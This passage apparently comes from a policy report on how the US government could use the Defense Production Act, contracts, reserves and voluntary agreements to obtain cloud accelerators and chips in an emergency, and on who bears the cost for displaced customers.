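A large customer might negotiate a stronger guarantee, such as a fixed payment for every hour of interruption from any cause. Section 707 could block a claim for that payment if a court treated it as damages. The provider might pay anyway to keep the customer. After *Hercules*, the provider could not expect the government to reimburse it unless its contract with the agency provided for reimbursement and Congress had appropriated the funds.

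### Late chips and contracts under foreign law

The same principles protect a chipmaker, and American sales law gives it another defence. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller may deliver late without breaching the contract if it was complying in good faith with a government order. The Fifth Circuit held that McDonnell Douglas could also raise this defence. When an order takes only part of a seller's output, the Code requires the seller to divide the rest fairly among its customers and warn them of delays. Cloud computing is a service rather than a sale of goods, so the Code may not entitle displaced cloud customers to a fair share of the remaining capacity.

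Causation could matter more for chips than for cloud time. In the earlier foundry example, the agency's expedited wafers delayed other customers' wafers by about half a day. If the foundry delivered a private order three weeks late because a machine had broken, the rated order would excuse only about half a day of the delay.

Buyers also have to complain in time. Eastern did not claim damages until May 1969, after the last jet had arrived, and it had told its shareholders that defence priorities were causing the delays. The Fifth Circuit said a jury should decide whether the airline had given adequate notice of a breach. A carmaker that thinks its chip supplier is using a small rated order to hide its own mistakes should say so early.

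Section 707 offers less certain protection when a foreign court hears the case. An American court would probably apply it even if the parties chose German or English law, because it is a federal statute. A foreign court or arbitrator would start with the law chosen in the contract. In most EU countries, the Rome I regulation allows but does not require a court to take account of mandatory rules in the country of performance that make performance unlawful.

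The outcome could therefore depend on where the chips are made. If a chipmaker must deliver from Arizona, it can argue that an American rated order made it unlawful to serve a German customer first. That argument is weaker if the contract allows delivery from a plant in Taiwan or Germany, where the rating has no legal force. The EU's liability rule would not help the chipmaker, because it protects only companies that obey EU priority orders. A contract clause that excuses delays caused by any government's priorities would probably be safer than relying on section 707 abroad.

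### What the government pays

Section 707 also protects the government as a customer. Its second sentence bars suppliers from charging more for a rated order than for comparable orders. If all the customers displaced for the agency's two weeks paid $1.50 an hour for replacements instead of $1, they would pay $4.2 million more in total. The agency's $8.4 million bill would not include that amount, so the agency would have less reason to request fewer machines or return them early.

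The provider might try to add the cost of moving customers to its price, arguing that no comparable order exists because ordinary customers don't ask it to displace others. But an extra charge that applied only to rated orders would look like the discrimination that section 707 prohibits. The provider would have a better case if it already charged private customers for clearing machines at short notice.

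### Could a displaced customer claim a taking?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A contract can be property, so the software company might claim that the agency took its right to the accelerators.

*Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) makes it difficult for displaced customers to claim compensation. Omnia had a valuable contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for 1918, and Omnia lost its bargain. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, which had merely become impossible to perform. A cloud customer who buys a service and owns no particular machine is in much the same position.

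*International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) reached the opposite result. The government had requisitioned the electricity of a power company at Niagara Falls, which was generated partly with water that a paper mill had the right to draw. The Court treated the mill's water right as property and required compensation. A cloud customer with an exclusive lease on identified servers might compare itself to the mill. A customer that owned the servers would have a stronger claim if the government took control of them.

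Neither case involved the DPA, and *Hercules* does not settle the matter because Thompson had abandoned its takings claim in the lower court. A customer would still face the objections that it lost the machines for only two weeks and that the provider, not the government, chose which customers to displace.

### How a court might review the order

A displaced customer could also ask a court to cancel the order, but the President's judgement that a contract is necessary or appropriate for the national defense would be hard to overturn. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that judges cannot review how the President uses discretion that a statute leaves to him. In *Eastern*, the Fifth Circuit called section 101 a sweeping delegation and said that civilian priority was "not a right" belonging to the contracting parties. A private customer that already had a rated order might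 therefore be unable to stop officials from favouring another one.

A judge would have more freedom to decide what the Act means, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. A customer could argue that computing time is not a service under the Act, that no department had approved the programme, or that its purpose was outside the definition of national defense. An order for epidemic forecasting would probably survive such a challenge. An order to help an American company train a better commercial model would be much easier to attack, since the definition does not include economic competition.

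The steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), shows that judges will sometimes act against a President in wartime. President Truman had seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority, even though the government said the strike would endanger national defence. But Truman had relied on his own constitutional powers instead of following the procedures Congress had provided, whereas an agency that used the Defense Production Act (DPA) correctly would be acting under a statute.

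If the emergency lasted two weeks, the agency might finish with the machines before a judge ruled on the order. The customer could ask for a temporary injunction, but the judge would have to weigh the customer's commercial loss against the government's claim of an emergency. Even if a court later ruled the order invalid, the customer could not recover damages from the provider, because section 707 also protects providers that complied with invalid orders.

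### The Tepezza shortage

COVID-19 vaccine production displaced Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease, which can cause double vision and, in severe cases, loss of sight. Horizon Therapeutics sold the drug, but the contract manufacturer Catalent filled the vials. In December 2020 Horizon announced that government-mandated vaccine orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA) had taken Catalent's production slots and that patients would face a shortage.

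Supplies resumed in April 2021 after an interruption of more than three months. Horizon's reported sales of the drug fell from about $344 million in the last quarter of 2020 to about $2 million in the first quarter of 2021, then rose to about $453 million in the second. The fall is only a rough measure of the company's loss, because some patients probably postponed treatment and bought the drug later. It also does not measure the delay's effect on patients' eyes.

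In March 2021 the Food and Drug Administration approved a change that let Horizon produce more vials in each production slot, so the recovery did not depend only on the vaccine orders ending. Cloud customers might similarly reduce their losses by rewriting software to use fewer accelerators, although this would take time and engineers.

The disruption to Tepezza's supply shows that a rated order can unintentionally interrupt an important product. A vaccine order requires a manufacturer to make the vaccine first, and the manufacturer then has to find the capacity. An order for accelerators could similarly interrupt hospital services that the cloud provider cannot identify.

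### The dispute over foreign vaccine supplies

The effect on vaccine makers abroad is harder to establish. In April 2021 Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, publicly asked President Biden to lift an "embargo" on American raw materials. American suppliers made many of the filters that vaccine makers needed, and many of the plastic bags that line the tanks where they grow cells.

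American officials replied that there was no export ban. This was accurate but incomplete, because suppliers with rated orders had to fill those first and could export only what was left. When a supplier has already promised every bag to American plants, this requirement may have almost the same effect as a ban. Later that month, the White House said it had found materials for India's production of the AstraZeneca vaccine. In June it removed the priority ratings from orders for the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi vaccines, which let suppliers decide whom to serve first.

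That decision suggests the ratings had affected foreign supplies, but it does not show how many doses were lost because of them. Demand for bags and filters had risen everywhere, so many foreign plants would have faced shortages even without the DPA. Poonawalla said the problem mainly affected production of the Novavax vaccine rather than AstraZeneca's, which made up most of his output at the time. The DPA probably made some foreign shortages worse, but any estimate of lost doses depends heavily on what suppliers would have done without the ratings.

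### Has the Act become a general economic tool?

Some critics see the harm to other customers as part of a wider objection. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the law "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". He says that presidents of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries while the definition of national defense kept expanding. *The Defense Production Act Has Become a License for Central Planning*, published in the magazine Reason, makes a similar complaint about the Biden and Trump administrations.

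*Defense Production Act Update* (Madsen and Williams, 2023) lists presidential decisions from December 2021 and 2022 on solar panels, insulation, heat pumps and infant formula, as well as submarines and large batteries. Home insulation is only indirectly connected to defence, even if energy security matters to the armed forces.

Most of those decisions authorised subsidies under Title III. These can waste public funds and favour particular companies, but they do not order a supplier to serve one customer before another. The infant formula decision is closer to the cloud example because it gave priority to formula makers' orders for ingredients. People who oppose using the Act for heat pumps may therefore accept a rated order in a real emergency, while supporters of industrial subsidies may still object to taking cloud capacity from a hospital's software supplier.

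The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* applies the overreach argument to President Biden's order on AI reporting. The group thought it a stretch to use a wartime law to make AI "safe, reliable, and effective" when neither industry nor Congress had agreed on what those words meant. It also doubted that AI could help design weapons, noting that a prize for matching a Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist was still unclaimed. AI models have since reached gold-medal standard in that competition, which weakens the group's doubt about weapons design but doesn't affect its objection to undefined terms.

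Defenders reply that Congress deliberately made the Act flexible. Congress widened the definition of national defense, and by 2023 it had reauthorised the Act 53 times, according to Neenan and Nicastro. It could have removed the newer purposes in any later reauthorisation. Dodge (2024), in a paper on the committee that coordinates the Act, calls the Act one of the government's most powerful and adaptable tools of industrial policy. He sees the main problem as most agencies' failure to use it effectively.

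This reply does not fully answer the critics, because Dodge accepts that the Act is a broad economic tool and considers that an advantage. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act* lists other work in which he proposes using the Act against rising prices. That is unlikely to reassure anyone who already thinks the Act has moved too far from defence.

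The argument also predates recent presidencies. In the 1970s GAO found that shortages of steel, aluminium and electronic parts were delaying federal programmes of vital national interest, which could not get priority ratings because they were not related to defence. GAO recommended that Congress consider extending the priority power to them. Defenders can cite this as evidence of a real need, while critics can point out that GAO expected Congress to change the law before agencies used the power more widely.

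Cecire (2025) takes a middle position. He finds that governments have used the Act inconsistently and coordinated its use unevenly, and suggests that Congress clarify when it is an emergency power and when it is a routine policy tool. That distinction would help cloud customers, who can prepare more easily for a rare emergency than for a power any agency might use during an ordinary shortage.

### Does compulsion deter investment?

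A company might build fewer data centres if it expected the government to take control of them. No published study appears to have measured this effect for cloud computing or chips, so the argument is based mainly on reasoning about incentives.

The direct cost to a provider should be small, because the agency pays the ordinary price. A larger danger is that customers will move to foreign providers or build their own data centres. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an order that takes a quarter of a region's accelerators for two weeks. A typical customer's expected loss is:

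0.02 × 0.25 × 336 hours ≈ 1.7 hours a year

Few customers would move because of that average. But the average matters less to a company that could go bankrupt after two weeks without computing. The risk would also grow if agencies began using ratings for ordinary shortages.

The defence industry offers some indirect evidence. Madsen and Williams report that rated orders have long been common in aerospace and that suppliers have learned to manage them. However, those suppliers have chosen to depend on government work, so their experience may not apply to a cloud provider with mostly private customers. Madsen and Williams also report that the government has been more reluctant to impose ratings on commercial companies that have shown no interest in supplying it. If cloud providers expect that restraint to continue, their present investment is weak evidence of how they would react to frequent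 orders.

### Would customers order too much?

The evidence that customers exaggerate their needs during shortages is stronger, although it does not come from the DPA. A 1997 supply-chain paper by Hau Lee and two co-authors showed how this happens when a supplier divides scarce goods in proportion to orders. A customer who needs 1,000 accelerators and expects a 25% cut has a reason to request 1,333. If every customer does the same, the provider sees a third more demand than exists and may build too much.

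A government order would not necessarily lead customers to inflate their bookings. They would have a reason to do so if the provider cut everyone by the same percentage, but much less reason if it protected critical services first. They also have to pay for committed capacity whether they use it or not. At a dollar an hour each, an extra 333 accelerators would cost about $2.9 million a year, which is a lot to spend to guard against an event that may never happen.

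The exemption for companies that use machines only for themselves might also lead an AI company to leave spare accelerators idle instead of renting them out, because two years without rentals would let it refuse a rated order. That would reduce the supply available to everyone, including the government. There is no public evidence that any company has done this, and at current rental prices most would probably earn more by renting out the machines and accepting the risk of a rated order.

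## Arranging access before an emergency

A rated order causes disputes partly because nobody has agreed in advance which customers will give up their machines, or who will pay for the disruption. An agency can settle these questions before an emergency through contracts, subsidies or its own computers. It can also ask for donations, which worked quickly in 2020.

### The computing consortium of 2020

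The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium gave researchers free time on supercomputers and commercial clouds. IBM began exploring the idea on March 11, 2020, and took it to the White House on March 17. Brase, Campbell and colleagues, who helped run the consortium, report in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2022) that the first research proposal arrived on March 24 and the first project started two days later.

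The founding members included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. Each agreed to provide computing at no cost, at its own risk and without liability to the others. These terms were set out in a short statement rather than a formal contract.

Within several months, the consortium had grown to 43 organisations, which together offered access to more than 600 petaflops of computing (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) and over 50,000 GPUs. That is twice as many GPUs as the agency in the example wants, but members also used their machines for other work. The consortium had no shared system for recording usage, so it is unclear how many GPUs its projects used at any one time.

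Scientists reviewed each proposal for its likely benefit, its technical feasibility and the team's experience with large computers. A second committee matched approved projects to machines, and the owner of each machine then gave the researchers access, usually within a day or two. The consortium moved this fast because it borrowed an application system that the National Science Foundation already used for nearly 2,000 requests a year. By early April it had matched 15 proposals with machines, according to Nextgov's *White House Expands Coronavirus-Focused Supercomputing Consortium* (2020).

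The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium eventually supported more than 115 projects. A team in San Diego forecast demand for hospital beds in California's counties, and the state published the model. Researchers at Duke University simulated air flow so that two patients could share a ventilator. Another group found three approved drugs that reduced the virus's ability to infect cells. Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020) reported that 27 projects had plans by July 2020 to move their results into experiments, clinics or policy.

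Brase and colleagues call the consortium's direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects on patient care could have helped people soonest but were less successful than basic research. Their teams often had little experience with supercomputers, and privacy rules limited their access to patient data. The consortium also supported only open, publishable research, which probably discouraged drug companies from using it.

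This model would suit an epidemic forecast but not a secret investigation of an AI accident. Companies might also be less generous in a shortage. At a dollar an hour each, 25,000 accelerators for two weeks would cost the donors $8.4 million in lost rent, which a large cloud company could easily afford. Taking the machines from paying customers would be a much bigger sacrifice, and the donors would have no rated order to protect them from those customers' claims.

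### The National Strategic Computing Reserve

In October 2021 the White House published a plan to make the arrangement permanent, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve*. Government agencies, universities and companies would sign agreements in advance to provide computers, software, data and experts in a crisis. A programme office would run at least one exercise a year and write the criteria for activating the reserve, which a separate federal body would approve.

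The plan estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and the software to connect the members' machines another $2 million. The main expense was spare capacity. Drawing on experience at other agencies, the National Science and Technology Council estimated that each participating agency would need to spend an extra 20% on computing every year. An agency with a $500 million computing budget would need another $100 million.

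Federal researchers would use the reserve capacity in normal times. Suppose federal agencies own 100,000 suitable accelerators and add 20,000 for the reserve. Their researchers would normally use all 120,000. If an emergency user took 25,000, the researchers would still have 95,000, only 5% fewer than before the expansion. In 2020, by contrast, the consortium delayed other scientific projects because it had no extra machines.

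The government has yet to build the reserve. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes it as "not yet an operational entity". In August 2024 the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, gathered 20 experts to discuss how the reserve might respond to a gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. They did not settle how serious a crisis should be before the reserve is activated, or whether it should support urgent operations, such as planning evacuation routes, as well as research.

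They considered legal authority a bigger obstacle than technology. Engineers could connect two agencies' systems fairly quickly, but getting permission to share them might take months, even in a crisis, and might require legislation. Access to data was another problem, because some agencies must publish their data while others must keep theirs private.

The reserve now has a pilot office, whose listed members include the Energy Department, the Army and the National Institutes of Health, but not FEMA or any cloud company. The office's latest activity listed by NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, is a workshop in March 2025. The office could perhaps advise an agency that needed 25,000 accelerators today, but it probably could not supply them.

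### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The blueprint compares the computing reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which has existed since the early 1950s. Airlines in the fleet promise to provide the military with aircraft and crews in a crisis. In return, they can compete for the Pentagon's peacetime passenger and cargo business.

The US Civil Reserve Air Fleet has three stages, ranging from a regional crisis to national mobilisation. The head of US Transportation Command activates a stage with the defense secretary's approval, and the airlines then have 24 or 48 hours to make their aircraft ready. The airlines still operate the aircraft with their own crews, and the Pentagon pays for the flights. The Pentagon has activated the fleet three times, for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation from Afghanistan in August 2021. The last activation used 18 aircraft from six airlines.

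Cloud providers could make similar promises. They might commit 5,000 accelerators for a regional disaster, 15,000 for a national one and 25,000 for a war, and keep running the machines themselves. Officials could inspect the sites and complete the security approvals in advance. Each provider would know the maximum number of accelerators the government could claim, so it could warn the customers who used them.

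Cloud providers would be harder to reward than airlines. Military flights are valuable business for many airlines, but a cloud provider that has sold all its accelerators has less reason to want another customer. The government might have to pay a standby fee instead. Renting 25,000 accelerators all year at a dollar an hour each would cost $219 million. If the provider could rent them at a 10% discount to customers who accept interruptions, a fee of about $22 million would cover its lost revenue. If those customers demanded half price, the fee would rise to about $110 million.

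Such a fee would move some of the cost of an emergency from displaced customers to the government. Unlike the software company in the earlier example, these customers would have accepted the risk of interruption in return for a lower price. But the arrangement covers only what providers have promised, so the government would still need a rated order if the emergency required more.

### Telecommunications Service Priority

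Microsoft had to identify its critical customers after the pandemic had begun. The Telecommunications Service Priority program avoids this problem by requiring users to register important lines in advance. Hospitals, emergency call centres and government offices can apply, although users outside the federal government need a federal sponsor. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assigns each line one of five priority levels, which determine the order of repairs.

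Carriers typically charge about $100 to register a line and $3 a month after that. A hospital with ten lines would pay about $1,000 at the start and $360 a year. Registrations expire unless users renew them, which removes lines that are no longer important.

A cloud register could work much the same way. A hospital would register only the system that reads its scans, not its whole account, and a software supplier could register a service that several hospitals share. The provider's scheduler would receive a priority label but no patient data. When a rated order arrived, the provider could take machines from unregistered customers first.

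The register would have to stay selective. In the region with 100,000 accelerators, the provider could easily find 25,000 unregistered ones if customers had registered 30,000. If they had registered 80,000, it would have to interrupt at least 5,000 registered ones. Government sponsors would need to reject weak applications, and a higher fee might discourage companies from registering everything they run.

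Cloud companies could start a register voluntarily, but a compulsory one would probably need a new law because the existing scheme is based on federal rules for communications carriers. A register would mainly protect hospitals and utilities while the provider filled the agency's order, and would not add any accelerators.

### Surge clauses in cloud contracts

An agency can also negotiate the right to buy more from a provider it already uses. The Pentagon has a standard clause for this, called a surge option, which covers both goods and services. It lets the government increase the quantity by up to a stated percentage or speed up delivery, and the two sides can agree on the price beforehand. An agency that normally rents 5,000 accelerators could ask for an option to add 400%, for a total of 25,000.

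The agency could use the option whenever the contract allowed, without finding a new supplier or waiting for a presidential decision. It would still need money from Congress to pay for the extra machines. The provider would want something in return, probably a standby fee like the one described above.

A provider's promise to expand service does not reserve any hardware. The $9 billion combined ceiling on the Pentagon's 2022 cloud contracts, for example, limits spending but does not set aside particular accelerators. If a provider has sold all its capacity when the agency calls, it may break its promise. The agency could claim damages, but it would still lack the computing capacity to run its epidemic model that week.

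A useful contract clause would specify the type of accelerator, the region, the network and the deadline in hours for delivery. It would also require the provider to keep enough customers whose work can be interrupted to free up the promised capacity. The agency could test the arrangement once a year by calling up 1,000 accelerators for a day, which would cost $24,000 at $1 per accelerator per hour. It could also strengthen the provider's commitment by adding a priority rating to the contract.

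### Government-owned computing

The government already owns enough accelerators for an order of this size. Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, has 63,744 GPUs, so the agency would need about 39% of them. The Energy Department could free them by pausing research, without displacing any private customers.

Aurora uses Intel GPUs, though, so the agency would have to adapt any software written for Nvidia's chips. Doing this before an emergency could avoid a delay. Other government supercomputers run classified work on nuclear weapons, which officials would be reluctant to interrupt.

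At Dodge's price for an H100, the chips for a dedicated emergency system would cost $750 million, or $150 million a year over five years. Electricity for a 44-megawatt site would add about $31 million a year at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. Servers, buildings and staff would probably bring the annual total above $219 million, the cost of renting the same number of accelerators all year. The government would therefore need to use the machines every day to justify owning them.

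The National AI Research Resource, the pilot programme that Dodge suggested expanding, could provide some of that everyday work. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) shows that a House bill to make the programme permanent had passed the full committee by June 2026. Four senators have introduced a bill with the same name, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. The House committee's summary covers researchers' access and does not mention emergencies. Congress could add a rule letting emergency users interrupt research on any machines the programme owns.

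### Stockpiles of chips

Storing accelerators in a warehouse would save electricity, but the chips would lose value even if nobody used them. Suppose a new generation arrives every two years and does twice as much work per chip. After four years, a stockpile of 25,000 would do the work of only 6,250 current chips. The stored chips would also need servers and power before anyone could use them.

Simple chips are much better suited to storage because some products use the same design for decades. Suppose a maker of hospital ventilators uses 10,000 control chips a month at $10 each. It could keep three months' supply for $300,000 and use the oldest chips first so that none became obsolete. Its factory could draw on the stock without waiting for a foundry or an official.

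After an earthquake disrupted production in Japan in 2011, Toyota asked its suppliers to keep two to six months' supply of chips. It coped better than most carmakers with the early part of the 2021 shortage, but by September 2021 it had to cut its planned global production by 40%. A stockpile can cover a gap of a few months, but not a year-long shortage of factory capacity.

A government that started to stockpile memory chips in 2026 would take them from other buyers and push prices even higher. It would do better to buy when demand is weak, which would also give manufacturers some income during a downturn.

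### Priority in return for subsidies

In 2022 Japan began to offer chipmakers up to half the cost of advanced plants, including as much as ¥476 billion for TSMC's joint venture in Kumamoto. In return, the companies must keep producing for at least ten years and increase output when chips are scarce. These conditions make it more likely that Japan will have chips in a crisis, but they don't give hospitals or ministries priority over other buyers. A plant already running at full capacity may also be unable to produce more.

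Under Japan's broader Economic Security Promotion Act, also from 2022, the government lists essential products and subsidises companies whose plans to supply them it has approved. The list includes semiconductors and cloud services. In April 2024 the economy ministry offered up to ¥72.5 billion to five companies, including Sakura Internet, for computers to develop AI. This support increases the amount of computing in Japan, but the Act does not give officials a general power to move a cloud company's customers off its machines.

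The United States has used its chip subsidies mainly for purposes other than emergency access. Awards under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 depend on progress in building plants and restrict the companies' expansion in China. Their public terms do not appear to include a general duty to fill emergency orders first, as European plants accept. The closest equivalent is a separate programme worth up to $3 billion that pays Intel to make advanced chips for defence. The government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, but it agreed to be a passive shareholder, so the stake does not let officials set Intel's production schedule.

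American officials can already send a rated order to any plant in the country, so they may need such a condition less than European officials do. A condition could still settle details in advance, such as how many wafers the plant will provide and how quickly. The government could also set conditions for cloud companies. If it leased federal land for a data centre with 500,000 accelerators, it could ask the company to set aside 5% of them in an emergency, enough for the agency's order.

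The government can only bargain this way when a company wants something from it. Once a company has received the subsidy or lease, officials may also hesitate to punish a broken promise if cancelling the project would leave the country with less capacity.

### Voluntary agreements between competitors

Several providers together could often fill an order with less disruption to customers than any one of them could alone. Suppose three companies have 12,000, 8,000 and 5,000 accelerators rented out on interruptible terms. Together they could supply 25,000 without affecting any other customers, if the agency's work could be split among the three. But competitors risk breaking antitrust law if they share information about capacity and customers, or agree on who will serve a buyer.

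Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets companies cooperate under government supervision. The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programmes. Officials then consult the companies and the antitrust authorities and draft an agreement. According to the Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*, before the agreement can take effect, the Justice Department must find that its purpose could not reasonably be achieved through a less anticompetitive agreement or without one.

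Companies that follow the approved agreement can use it as a defence against antitrust claims. Section 708 also gives them a defence against claims for breach of contract, if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out the agreement during an emergency. They must still try to limit the customer's losses. The contract defence could matter a great deal to cloud providers, because it might protect them when they evict customers under an agreement they joined voluntarily.

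The government is now trying to use this power for munitions. On June 11, 2026, President Trump determined that limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks might prevent the country from making enough weapons. He authorized the Secretary of War to set up voluntary agreements (Federal Register, 2026). This started the formal process, but the companies and the department still had to produce an agreement.

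Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said he wanted munitions suppliers to "communicate and work together, essentially collude". For example, he wanted to bring together all the companies interested in making solid rocket motors to discuss how the Pentagon should buy them. There are now 10 to 12 such companies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026). They might also discuss material shortages and how long it takes to certify a new product.

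These agreements take a long time to prepare. Cadenazzi started work on the plan in September 2025, and the President's determination came nine months later, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026). The Energy Department was not much faster with an agreement for the nuclear industry. An executive order provided the necessary finding in May 2025, and the department issued its rules in August and held a public meeting in October, according to the Department of Energy (2025). By April 2026 it was ready to report on approved plans of action, as PolicyRisk's *DOE Announces Hybrid Meeting on Defense Production Act Consortium Progress* (2026) notes.

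An earlier agreement on medical supplies for the COVID-19 pandemic took effect in August 2020, five months after the President declared a national emergency. Companies and officials were still meeting under it more than a year later, and FEMA had to publish notices of those meetings (FEMA, 2021).

A cloud agreement would therefore be of little use unless the government prepared it before the emergency. Providers could agree in advance on how to report spare capacity, which machines to free first and how to share the burden. In a crisis, they might then need only hours to carry out the plan. Shipping companies already have a similar arrangement, the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement. They commit space on their ships in stages and receive preference for the Pentagon's peacetime cargo, and section 708 protects their joint planning.

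But any company can refuse to join, and the largest providers might use the meetings to learn about smaller rivals or to agree on terms that suit themselves. Government supervision reduces this danger, but officials would need to understand the cloud market well enough to notice such behavior.

### The routes compared with a rated order

The times in the table apply only if the agency's software and security approvals are ready. The computing reserve, the cloud standby fleet and the cloud register do not yet exist, so their entries describe how they would probably work.

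| Route | Trigger | Speed | Who bears the main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated order | An agency's order for an approved national defense programme | A reply within hours in an emergency, then days to clear machines | Displaced customers | Uncertain legal reach over some cloud services |
| Donated computing | A crisis that persuades owners to help | Days | Donors and the users they delay | Owners can refuse or withdraw |
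| Computing reserve | Criteria approved in advance | Days | Agencies, through about 20% more spending on computing | Officials have not settled its scope or legal authority |
| Cloud standby fleet | Activation of an agreed stage | One or two days | The government, through a standby fee or other business | Limited to the capacity that providers have promised |
| Cloud priority register | An outage or a large eviction | Immediate protection for registered services | Registered users, through small fees | Adds no capacity |
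| Surge clause | The agency uses its option | Hours or days, if the provider has kept room | The government, through a higher contract price | The provider may have sold the machines |
| Government-owned computing | A decision by the department that owns it | Hours or days | Taxpayers and delayed researchers | Expensive unless researchers use it every day |
| Chip stockpile | A shortage | Immediate for simple parts, much slower for accelerators | Whoever owns the stock | Advanced chips become obsolete |
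| Subsidy condition | A shortage that meets the agreed terms | Usually months for new chips | Taxpayers | Covers only supported companies |
| Voluntary agreement | A presidential finding, then an approved plan | Months to prepare, perhaps hours to use | Participating companies and any customers they displace | Companies can refuse to join |
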